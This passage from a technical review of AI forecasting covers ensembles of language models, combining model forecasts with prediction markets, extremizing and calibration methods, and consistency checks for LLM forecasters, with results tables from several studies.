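Different models should share fewer mistakes than repeated runs of one model, since their developers trained them on different data and in different ways. In an early demonstration in 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of twelve language models. According to Aitchison and colleagues, the median matched a tournament crowd of about 900 people.

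Models from different companies still have much in common. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and history. The correlation was about 0.8 between OpenAI's models and 0.6 to 0.7 between models from different families. The questions had known answers, and the correlation could be higher or lower for forecasts.

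Aitchison and colleagues at Mantic measured the value of diversity on 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's tournament for bots in the second quarter of 2025. They tested five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting. All five used research collected in advance, so the differences between their forecasts came from how they used it. The researchers then scored every possible team of five forecasts with at most three from any one model.

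The best team had two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. To measure how much each model mattered, the researchers compared this team with the best one they could form without that model. On the scale used for Mantic's training results, where perfect foresight scores 100, removing Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points and removing the trained model lowered it by 0.6. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. Grok was only the third most accurate model by itself, but its forecasts differed more from the rest.

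The details of this result are less certain than the general point. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best of 101 possible teams on the same 113 questions they used to score it, which favors whichever team got lucky, and they did not calculate confidence intervals. The limit of three forecasts per model also meant that no team could consist of a single model. The researchers trust the order of the models more than the size of the differences between them.

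In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of whether two weaker models can replace a stronger one. They took forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench and arranged the models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. In each group, they compared the most accurate model with pairs of the others. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the strongest model.

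Pairing is harder than that figure suggests. Groups had about 70 pairs on average, and the researchers used the test results to find the successful ones. A randomly chosen pair would have matched the strongest model only 28% of the time with weights fitted to past outcomes, and 6% of the time with a plain average.

The fitted weights did not have to add up to 1, so they could also raise or lower all of a pair's forecasts, which is a form of recalibration. The strongest model's forecasts were not adjusted this way in the main comparison. Peng and colleagues ran a control experiment and concluded that recalibrating individual models could not generally explain the gains.

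Their results are more encouraging for someone who has two models and doesn't know which is better. The plain average did at least as well as the better model in 66% of pairs. It needs no past outcomes, whereas fitted weights need many and may become inaccurate when a developer replaces one of the models.

### When more forecasts make the result worse

Adding a less accurate forecaster to a team helps if the new forecasts differ enough from the existing ones to make up for the lower accuracy. Otherwise it can make the team's forecasts worse, as it did in Metaculus's FutureEval. In summer 2026, the median of the ten best bots was only 0.26 points behind the professionals, but Wilson reports that the median of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind. The full team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the professionals did. Every team of 30 or more bots did worse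 than the team of ten.

A median partly protects against a few bad bots, but not if most of the bots are much weaker than the best. Metaculus could leave out the weak ones because it had their results on other questions. The size of a team seems to matter less than who is in it. Peng and colleagues found little benefit from larger teams. Some combination of weaker models matched the strongest one in 11 groups with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

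Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) found in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* that averaging models' forecasts rarely beat the best single model. They had language models compare 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter two at a time, while the projects were still raising money, and predict which would raise more. These comparisons produced a ranking of all 30 projects for each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the amounts the projects eventually raised, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Combining the top three models or all 20 gave worse results.

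The one exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini, which had scored 0.71 alone. Together they reached 0.77, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Adding the best human expert, who scored 0.45, lowered Gemini's result to 0.67. Under the condition for two forecasters, a partner of nearly equal skill may help, but a much weaker one has to bring a great deal of new information. These cases fit that condition, although it applies to Brier scores and not to rankings.

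Csaszar and colleagues compared the ensembles with the model that turned out to be best, which nobody could have identified beforehand. When they repeated the test on a second set of projects, the correlation between the models' standings in the two tests was about 0.54. The winner of one test is therefore a good choice for the next, but far from certain to win again. A user without a long record of results may do better by averaging the forecasts of several strong models than by guessing which model is strongest.

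### Adding a model to a market or a crowd

Sometimes a question already has a market price or a forecast from a human crowd. A model's forecast can improve on it even if the model is less accurate, as happened when Alur and colleagues averaged their system's forecasts with market prices. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when to expect this. They write the combined forecast as

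combined = market + λ × (model − market),

where λ is the weight on the model. If a market gives an interest-rate cut a 70% chance, a model gives it 55% and λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%.

Let d be the model's forecast minus the market's, and e the market's forecast minus the outcome. The best weight and the resulting improvement in the Brier score are

λ = −mean(d × e) ÷ mean(d²)

improvement = mean(d × e)² ÷ mean(d²).

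The product d × e is negative when the market is too high and the model is lower, or when the market is too low and the model is higher. If this is usually the case, the model should get a positive weight. If the differences between the model and the market are unrelated to the market's errors, the best weight is zero, no matter how accurate the model is on its own.

Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 resolved questions with four open models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta. The models could not search and did not see the outside forecast. The best model had a Brier score of 0.095, compared with 0.076 for the outside forecasts after recalibration. Combining all four models with the outside forecasts still lowered the score by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The table shows results for the five largest sources.

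| Source of the outside forecast | Questions | Brier score alone | Brier score with the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (market) | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| Manifold (market) | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| Crowd questions in ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 |
| INFER (crowd) | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |
| Statistical forecasts of US economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 |

There was no clear gain on Polymarket. Models also contributed less where more people had taken part: their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. In the interest-rate example, a weight of 0.03 would move the market's 70% only to about 69.6%. A test on 1,173 later questions gave an improvement of similar size, but its interval included zero.

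The AIA Forecaster received a much larger weight on actively traded markets, 0.33 (interval 0.12 to 0.47). Much of the difference may come from its ability to search for recent news, which the four open models lacked. But on the 76 market questions from ForecastBench, averaging the system's forecasts with the market price made them slightly worse, raising the Brier score from 0.075 to 0.079. The system already had access to the price on those questions, so the average counted it twice, and 76 questions is a small sample for estimating a weight.

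Tiwari and colleagues also tested showing a model the outside forecast before it gave its own. The possible improvement from combining the two forecasts fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. If software will later combine an assistant's forecast with a market price, the assistant should therefore make its forecast before looking up the price. If the assistant's answer will be used alone, it should see the price first, because that made the AIA Forecaster more accurate.

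### Comparison with human teams

Teamwork improved people's forecasts in the IARPA tournament more than averaging or a supervisor improved the AIA Forecaster's. A month before questions resolved, teamwork had lowered untrained people's Brier score from 0.22 to 0.18, or about 18%. Using ten runs and a supervisor instead of a single run lowered the AIA Forecaster's score by 6%, and averaging alone accounted for more than half of that. The questions were different, and the AIA Forecaster had less room to improve because a single run was already far more accurate than an untrained volunteer.

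The human figure compares individuals' own forecasts, not averages, so it shows that people forecast better after working with others, partly because they were less biased and better informed. Averaging runs of one model can't correct a bias that all the runs share. It also can't give one run a fact that another run found, although the average partly reflects that fact.

A supervisor with search is closer to a team because it can use everything the ten agents found and check the points where they disagree. But unlike the team members, the agents never read each other's work or revise their own forecasts, and they have no reputation with teammates to protect.

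Letting the agents communicate could supply some of what is missing, but it could also make averaging less useful. The models in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment added less once they had seen another forecast, and ten agents that read each other's drafts might all adopt one agent's mistake. The AIA Forecaster reduces this risk by collecting all ten forecasts before the supervisor reads any of them.

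## Extremizing and other corrections to finished probabilities

After its ten runs and supervisor step, Alur and colleagues' AIA Forecaster applies a formula that moves the forecast away from 50%. A correction like this needs no new research and can be applied to probabilities from people or machines. It can also make good forecasts worse, so it matters whether and why the original forecasts were too cautious.

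### The formula and its price

Extremizing, which multiplies a forecast's log odds by a number d above 1, turns a probability p into

pᵈ ÷ (pᵈ + (1 − p)ᵈ).

Platt scaling, a more general correction from machine learning, fits a straight line to forecasts on resolved questions:

corrected log odds = a × original log odds + b.

The usual method is to choose the a and b that give the best logarithmic score. With b = 0 and a above 1, Platt scaling is extremizing, and a is the multiplier d. A slope a below 1 moves forecasts toward 50%, which corrects overconfidence. The intercept b shifts every forecast in the same direction, toward "yes" or "no", which extremizing can't do.

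The AIA Forecaster uses d = √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 70% has log odds of 0.85, and multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.47, which corresponds to a probability of 81%. The new forecast has the better expected Brier score only if the true frequency of such events is above about 76%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If the original 70% was calibrated, the correction worsens the expected score by (0.813 − 0.700)², or 0.013. The table gives the corresponding figures for other forecasts.

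| Original forecast | Corrected with d = √3 | Correction helps if such events happen more than | Added Brier score if the original was calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 63% | 0.005 |
| 70% | 81% | 76% | 0.013 |
| 80% | 92% | 86% | 0.014 |
| 90% | 98% | 94% | 0.006 |
| 95% | 99.4% | 97% | 0.002 |

A needless correction worsens the Brier score most for forecasts near 80% and only a little at 95%. The logarithmic score worsens by 0.037 at 70% and by a maximum of about 0.078 near 90%. At 95% it still worsens by 0.063, because the corrected forecast of 99.4% is penalized so heavily when it is wrong.

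Alur and colleagues write that the correction helps only when a forecast is already on the right side of 50%. That is true of any single question, but over many questions, some of the 70% forecasts should end up on the wrong side. If a fifth of them do, the events happen 80% of the time and the correction still helps on average.

### Why an average can be too cautious

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) identify two causes of why averaged forecasts tend to be too moderate. One is random error near the ends of the probability scale. Suppose an event has a 95% chance of happening. One forecaster gets this right, and two others are off by 2 in log odds, in opposite directions. Their forecasts are 95%, 99.3% and 72%. The mean is only 89%, because the scale has much less room above 95% than below it. The median is still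 95%, as is the probability obtained by averaging the log odds and converting back.

The other cause is that each forecaster is cautious because they lack some of the evidence, and averaging preserves that caution even though the group knows more than any one member.

Suppose three forecasters each say 70%, and each would have said 50% without any evidence. If their evidence is independent, their log odds add up to 3 × 0.847 = 2.54, which is a probability of 93%. If all three read the same article, the right answer is still 70%. The correct multiplier for the log odds is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the forecasts and their median are the same in both, so you can't tell from them which multiplier to use.

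Neither cause requires any forecaster to be badly calibrated on average. Forecasters might also hedge, giving 70% when their evidence justifies 80%, as Alur and colleagues suspect language models do. Hedging justifies correcting even a single forecast, whereas pooling separate evidence justifies correcting only the combined forecast.

The right adjustment also depends on the base rate. Suppose the three forecasters with independent evidence know that 90% of similar events happen. Each must then have seen enough evidence against the event to lower their forecast from 90% to 70%. Together, their evidence implies a probability of only 14%. Extremizing from 50% would move the average in the wrong direction, to 81% or more. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2022) therefore recommends defining extremizing as a move away from the base rate instead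 of away from 50%. It also describes cases where the average should move toward the base rate. Its method moved the average that way much more often when the individual forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

### How far to move a human crowd

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) averaged the log odds of forecasts from a group of more than 1,300 people and multiplied the result by a single number estimated from data. They consider the formula robust against overfitting, or fitting chance patterns, because it has only one parameter. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) is less confident, because even one number can fit noise when researchers choose it after seeing the outcomes.

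Unlike an average, an extremized forecast can be lower or higher than every individual forecast. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) take the success of such forecasts as a sign that people disagree because they interpret different information, not just because they make random errors around the same answer.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) derives a multiplier without using any data. In its setup, several experts estimate a quantity, and an imagined opponent distributes information among them to make the combined estimate as bad as possible. The score is the share of the possible improvement over the prior that the combined estimate achieves, where the prior is what someone would estimate before hearing from any expert. A score of 100% means doing as well as someone with all the experts' information. With five experts, picking one at random guarantees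 20%, a plain average guarantees 34%, and an average moved away from the prior guarantees 41%. The multiplier on the average's distance from the prior approaches √3 as the number of experts grows.

These guarantees assume, roughly, that each additional piece of information is worth less than the one before. The assumption excludes cases where the pieces are useful only in combination. Suppose two experts each see a different one of two coin tosses and forecast whether the tosses match. Together they know the answer, but each must say 50%, so no multiplier can recover it from their forecasts.

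The derivation supports multiplying log odds by √3 less strongly than the number's precision suggests. It concerns estimates of quantities, not log odds, and it moves their average away from the prior, which need not be 50%. The multiplier is also chosen to protect against the worst case, and real forecasters may be far from that. Neyman and Roughgarden show that no fixed multiplier suits every group. When all the experts have the same information, the right multiplier is 1, and using √3 loses (√3 − 1)², or 54%, of the possible improvement.

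Sevilla nonetheless applied their multiplier to log odds on 899 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions. The forecasts in the table give more weight to recent predictions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average log odds | 0.116 |
| Moved away from 50%, with a multiplier of 1.55 chosen in hindsight | 0.111 |
| Moved away from 50%, with Neyman and Roughgarden's multiplier | 0.111 |
| Moved away from the 36% base rate, with the same multiplier | 0.106 |

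The multiplier from theory did as well as the one chosen in hindsight. Using the base rate added a further gain of the same size, but the 36% base rate came from the same questions, so nobody could have known it exactly at the time.

Moving forecasts away from 36% also raises those in the middle of the scale. With a multiplier of √3, 50% becomes 60%. That suited the Metaculus crowd, but it would be a mistake for the versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini that already overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. Those models need an intercept that lowers their forecasts, and its size can be estimated only from their own record.

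### Ten runs of one model

Extremizing a human crowd's combined forecast makes sense largely because people know different things. Ten runs of one model share all their training and often find the same articles, so the argument for extremizing their combined forecast is much weaker.

Random error near the ends of the scale doesn't explain much either. It affects the mean but not the median, and the two scored almost the same in the AIA Forecaster's averaging test.

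Separate evidence could still play some part, because each run chooses its own searches. But runs with very different evidence should disagree, and these mostly agreed. Averaging improved the Brier score by 0.0042. That gain always equals the average squared distance between the runs and their mean, so the typical distance was only about 6.5 percentage points. In a comment on Sevilla's post, Neyman suggested extremizing less when forecasts vary less, because forecasters who agree closely probably share more of their information.

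A simple model shows how quickly shared information reduces the right multiplier. Suppose each of k forecasters is calibrated, starts from 50% and has normally distributed evidence. Suppose also that, among events with the same outcome, any two forecasters' log odds have a correlation of c. Then

d = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c).

For ten forecasters, the multiplier is 10 when c is 0, about 1.8 when c is 0.5, and 1.1 when c is 0.9. The multiplier that worked best for the AIA Forecaster, 2.27, would require a correlation of about 0.38. Runs with a correlation that low would differ by much more than 6.5 points.

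More likely, the individual runs were too cautious. If an average is too cautious and most runs are close to it, most runs must be too cautious too. This supports the hedging explanation for o3, the OpenAI model that Alur and colleagues mainly used. They could test it by finding the best multiplier for a single run, then for averages of two, five and ten runs. A multiplier well above 1 for a single run would suggest hedging, while one that starts near 1 and rises with the number of runs would suggest separate evidence.

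Using a supervisor further weakens the case for extremizing. If the supervisor has read all ten runs and combined their evidence properly, extremizing to account for the runs' separate evidence would count that evidence twice. The only remaining reason to extremize would be to correct any hedging by the runs or the supervisor.

### Tests on language models

Alur and colleagues compared four corrections on the ForecastBench questions they had used to test averaging. The first extremizes the average log odds, and the second applies Platt scaling to the average probability. The third, ordinary least squares, fits a straight line to the probabilities themselves. The fourth, isotonic regression, sorts the forecasts and fits a step function to the observed frequencies, requiring only that the function never decreases. This flexibility means it can correct a forecaster who is overconfident at 90%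 but underconfident at 60%, but it also makes the method more likely to fit noise.

The table gives the Brier scores. "Fixed" means a multiplier of √3. For the middle column, the researchers corrected each forecast with a formula fitted to all the other forecasts in the test. For the last column, they fitted the formula to a different set of questions.

| Correction | Fixed | Fitted to the same set | Fitted to a different set |
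|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremized average log odds | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Ordinary least squares | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Without any correction, the score was 0.1140. Platt scaling with the fixed multiplier improved it by 0.0064, and fitting the line to the questions being scored added only 0.0005. When fitted to different questions, the line lost almost half of its gain and isotonic regression lost nearly all of its gain. The fixed multiplier of √3, which came from theory, thus worked better than corrections fitted to different questions. But there was no particular reason for √3 to be right for ten runs of o3, so this result gives little reason to expect it to suit another system.

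The gain may also be slightly overstated. Alur and colleagues report the same score, 0.1076, for their complete system on these questions. If that figure includes the supervisor's work, up to 0.0015 of the improvement came from the supervisor rather than the correction.

Correcting only the machine's forecasts can make a comparison with people unfair, and here the correction moved the AIA Forecaster ahead of the superforecasters. With its supervisor but no correction, the system scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.1110. To make the comparison fairer, Alur and colleagues applied the same formula to the superforecasters' median, with a range of multipliers. The superforecasters scored best with a multiplier of 1.72, but the system, still using √3, stayed ahead even though their multiplier was chosen in hindsight.

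The one-sided correction therefore doesn't explain the system's lead, but the lead may be due to chance. It was 0.0034 over the uncorrected superforecasters (p = 0.15), and correcting their forecasts shrank it. The two groups' best multipliers may also have different causes. The superforecasters largely worked alone, so their median probably left more separate evidence unused than an average of similar runs did.

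Murphy tested Platt scaling on newer models and found less to correct. In preliminary results for Kimi K2.5, scaling raised the Brier Index, where higher is better, by 0.72 points with market prices in the prompt and by 1.48 points without them. A version that also applied a separate shift to the forecasts for each question source raised the index by 0.98 and 1.80 points, respectively. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no clear overall gain.

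The models and questions differ from those Alur and colleagues used, so several explanations are possible. Gemini may hedge less than o3 did. Murphy also averaged log odds in that comparison. When the runs agree on a direction, this keeps the combined forecast further from 50% than averaging probabilities does. And market prices leave less to correct, as the results for Kimi K2.5 suggest.

Murphy's system was overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. A single multiplier for both sources would make one of these problems worse. Separate intercepts can't fully solve this, because an intercept corrects a bias toward "yes" or "no". Correcting a source's over- or underconfidence requires a separate multiplier, unless nearly all of its questions turn out the same way.

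Murphy also tried the opposite correction, moving the forecast toward 50% when the five runs disagreed. This assumes that disagreement is noise, whereas Neyman took it as a sign of separate evidence and so suggested extremizing more. When Murphy tuned the correction's strength on past questions, the best setting left the forecast unchanged.

### A calibrator that reads the question

Every correction so far treats all forecasts of 70% alike, or at least all those from one source. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, trained a small language model to correct each forecast according to the question. Their Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator works in three steps:

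1. A large language model gives a probability for the question.
2. The calibrator, a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters, receives the question and that probability.
3. It produces a distribution over possible probabilities, built from beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the spread expresses how uncertain that forecast is.

Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on 7,824 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, using each question's outcome and human forecasts. For Metaculus, these were the forecasts of many individuals. Polymarket publishes only prices, so they used the range of prices over the life of the market.

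They tested the calibrator on 1,614 later questions from the same platforms and on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. The table gives Brier scores, with expected calibration error in parentheses.

| Model and test questions | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, same platforms | 0.146 (0.104) | 0.129 (0.034) | 0.129 (0.038) | 0.125 (0.027) |
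| Qwen3-32B, same platforms | 0.158 (0.111) | 0.142 (0.079) | 0.137 (0.040) | 0.133 (0.046) |
| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | 0.238 (0.097) | 0.251 (0.148) | 0.244 (0.141) | 0.228 (0.059) |
| Qwen3-8B, Kalshi | 0.258 (0.116) | 0.258 (0.146) | 0.258 (0.152) | 0.235 (0.061) |

The uncorrected forecasts were overconfident, so extremizing them, for example with the AIA Forecaster's multiplier, would have made them worse. Alur and colleagues found the opposite with o3. The forecasts here each came from a single answer by one model, while the AIA Forecaster searched for news and averaged ten runs.

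Platt scaling and isotonic regression did well on questions from the platforms they were fitted to, but on Kalshi they worsened calibration for both models. (Dai and colleagues fitted the Platt line to the probability instead of its log odds, so their version differs from the formula above.) The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator still helped on Kalshi, although a score of 0.228 is not much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

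Unlike a curve that always rises, the calibrator can also change the order of the forecasts, because it can correct two forecasts of 70% differently if the questions differ. When an event that happened was paired at random with one that didn't, Claude Sonnet 4's forecast was higher for the event that happened in 72.3% of pairs. The calibrator raised this to 74.2%.

In that respect the calibrator is partly a second forecaster. When Dai and colleagues trained it without the large model's probability, it scored 0.140 from the question alone, better than Claude's uncorrected 0.146. Some of the improvement therefore resembles the gain from averaging two forecasters. The human forecasts also contributed, since without them the calibrator scored 0.128 on Claude's forecasts, almost the same as Platt scaling.

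The experiment also helps show how much of the gain from reinforcement learning could come from simple recalibration instead. Dai and colleagues tested the model from *Future-as-Label* alongside Qwen3-32B, the model it started from. On the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, the trained model and Qwen3-32B with isotonic regression both scored 0.137. Training slightly improved the ordering of the forecasts, raising the share of correctly ordered pairs from 66.1% to 67.7%, while recalibration barely changed it. The comparison favors isotonic regression because Dai and colleagues fitted it to questions from the same platforms. On Kalshi, the trained model scored 0.258 and isotonic regression scored 0.244, both worse than the 0.238 of the unmodified Qwen3-32B.

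### Choosing a correction

Without a record of resolved questions, it is safest to leave a single model's probabilities unchanged. The models tested so far have erred in both directions, and a multiplier of √3 improves the Brier score only if the right multiplier is above about 1.3. A moderate multiplier is easier to justify for combined forecasts when the forecasters have clearly used different information, such as people working separately or models with different sources.

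A developer can estimate the multiplier from a record of past forecasts, but a small record gives an imprecise estimate. Suppose every forecast is either 80% or 20%, and all of them are perfectly calibrated, so the right multiplier is 1. With 100 independent questions, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.18, so chance alone could easily produce an estimate of 1.3. With 400 questions, the standard error is about 0.09.

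One remedy is to move only part of the way from 1 to the estimate. Suppose the estimate is 1.6 with a standard error of 0.2, and experience with similar systems suggests that the right multiplier is usually within about 0.3 of 1. Weighting the two by their precision gives

1 + 0.6 × 0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.2²) = 1.42.

The correction should also have fewer parameters when the record of past forecasts is small. A slope alone is a reasonable start, and an intercept is worth adding if the forecasts lean consistently toward "yes" or "no". Isotonic regression and separate corrections for each topic need many more questions.

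The developer should fit any correction formula to earlier questions and test it on later ones, comparing it with no correction. All the forecasts for one question must stay on the same side of that split. Murphy's calibration data had 791 outcomes from 355 different questions. When Murphy fitted the correction to all outcomes but one, other dates for the same question could remain in the fitting data, so the results may look better than they would on new questions. The test questions should also resemble the ones users will ask, because the simple corrections transferred badly to Kalshi. The developer should repeat the test after changing the model, the number of runs or the access to market prices, since any of these can change which correction is right.

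Correcting probabilities one at a time can also make them incoherent. If three candidates each have a one-in-three chance of winning an election, extremizing by a factor of √3 gives each of them 23%, and the total falls to 69%. Extremizing preserves the total for an event and its opposite, but adding an intercept does not. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.3, forecasts of 60% that a bill will pass and 40% that it will fail become 53% and 33%.

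## Consistency checks: testing forecasts without knowing the outcomes

If a forecaster gives a bill a 53% chance of passing and a 33% chance of failing, we know before the vote that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, because the true chances add up to 100%. The contradiction alone isn't enough to tell which one. Consistency checks look for such contradictions, so they can test forecasts about the 2040s as easily as forecasts about next month.

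*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed these checks for AI systems that are better at a task than the people evaluating them. Its first example was chess, where mirroring a position doesn't change who is winning, nor does rotating a board that has no pawns. Yet these changes sometimes moved the estimates of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, by as much as 69 percentage points. Even an amateur can tell from such a difference that at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

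The researchers then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about the future. The table gives the share of question sets with a strong violation. For negation, a violation was strong if the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Check | Example | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will women hold over half of the US Senate in 2035? Will they hold half or less? | 52.6% | 10.9% |
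| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question about Cavendish bananas' share of exports | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The men's 100-meter world record in five future years, which can't get slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between answers explained little of the inconsistency. When the researchers repeated a question word for word instead of paraphrasing it, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations.

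GPT-4's high violation rate on Bayes' rule does not necessarily show a special weakness, because each check had its own scoring formula and the rates cannot be compared without a common unit. The formula for Bayes' rule took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 4 percentage points counted as a strong violation.

### Ten checks

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) supplied that unit and extended the list to ten checks for yes-or-no questions. In the table, A and B come from two of the paper's questions. A is the United States passing a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, and B is Canada implementing a nationwide AI policy by then. C is any third event. For each check, the last column gives invented answers that fail it.

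| Check | Law | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | A 60%, not A 60% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | A 70%, A reworded 40% |
| Consequence | If one event implies another, it can't be more likely | B before 2028 50%, B before 2030 40% |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | A 30%, B 50%, both 35% |
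| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | A 30%, B 50%, either 45% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | A 30%, B 50%, either 70%, both 20% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | A 30%, B but not A 40%, either 60% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | A 30%, B given A 60%, both 25% |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(all three) | 50%, 50%, 50%, all three 25% |
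| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | B 50%, A given B 40%, A given not B 20%, A 45% |

The paraphrase check is in a sense the most basic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that a probability that changes with the wording of the question is attached to a description rather than to an event, so the other laws of probability don't apply to it.

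### Two measures of inconsistency

Paleka and colleagues treat a forecaster's probabilities as market prices and ask how much a trader could be sure of winning against them. The trader replaces the forecaster's probabilities with new ones, and for each question earns the improvement in the logarithmic score:

profit = ln(trader's probability of the actual outcome) − ln(forecaster's probability of it).

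The arbitrage measure is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee. Suppose the forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation, and the trader moves both to 50%. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.182 on the first question, since ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) = −0.182. The correct answer to the second question is then "no", which the forecaster gave a 40% chance, so the trader gains ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) = 0.223. The total profit is 0.041 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm), and it is the same if the event does not happen. Any other coherent pair of probabilities would earn the trader less in one of the two cases.

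For a forecast p of an event and n of its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 × ln(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)).

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give 0.010, and Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed at 0.01 or above. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points from 100%, but those forecasts give 0.057 because the logarithmic score is more sensitive near 0% and 100%.

Their other measure, which they call frequentist, compares a contradiction with the noise that even a good forecaster would produce. They imagine someone with an accurate simulation of the world who runs it 400 times for each question and reports how often the event occurred. Chance alone would make that person's answers slightly inconsistent. For negation, the measure is

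|p + n − 1| ÷ √(p(1 − p) + n(1 − n)),

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. A value above 0.129 counts as a violation, which the imaginary forecaster would produce by chance about 1% of the time. Two forecasts of 60% give 0.29, almost six standard deviations from consistency.

### Whether consistent models forecast better

To test whether these measures are related to accuracy, Paleka and colleagues needed questions with known outcomes. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 from a larger set that software had generated from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o then combined the questions into logically related sets. For checks that join two separate questions, a language model rated how relevant the questions were to each other, to avoid combining unrelated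 topics such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another step rejected sets whose questions did not have the intended logical relationship.

The models were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, all long superseded. They answered each question separately and without search, and most were tested on 500 sets of questions per check. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed the negation check on more than half the sets. Some of those failures could be due to faulty questions, since the questions were also verified automatically.

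The next table gives the correlation between each measure and the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Arbitrage, site questions | Arbitrage, news questions | Frequentist, site questions | Frequentist, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
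| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The conditional checks correlated most strongly with the Brier score, and the negation check was useless on the news questions. Part of the correlation arises because better models do better on both the checks and the forecasts. But error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions, so the combined checks seem to capture something more specific than general ability.

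The individual correlations are very uncertain. Paleka and colleagues ran 15 forecasters, some of which were versions of the same model, and excluded any that scored worse than always answering 50%. Even with 14 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.86, and the negative correlations could easily be due to chance.

A later training experiment also suggests that the negation check is a poor guide to accuracy. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to forecast, and it became more accurate but did worse on negation.

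### What passing a check proves

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, failing only the "but" check and the two conditional ones. For example, 50% for A and 50% for B given A imply 25% for both together, but this forecaster answers 50%, which would give a trader a guaranteed profit of 0.069. Those three checks are among the best predictors of accuracy, perhaps partly because a weak model that falls back on 50% whenever it is unsure will look consistent on most of the others.

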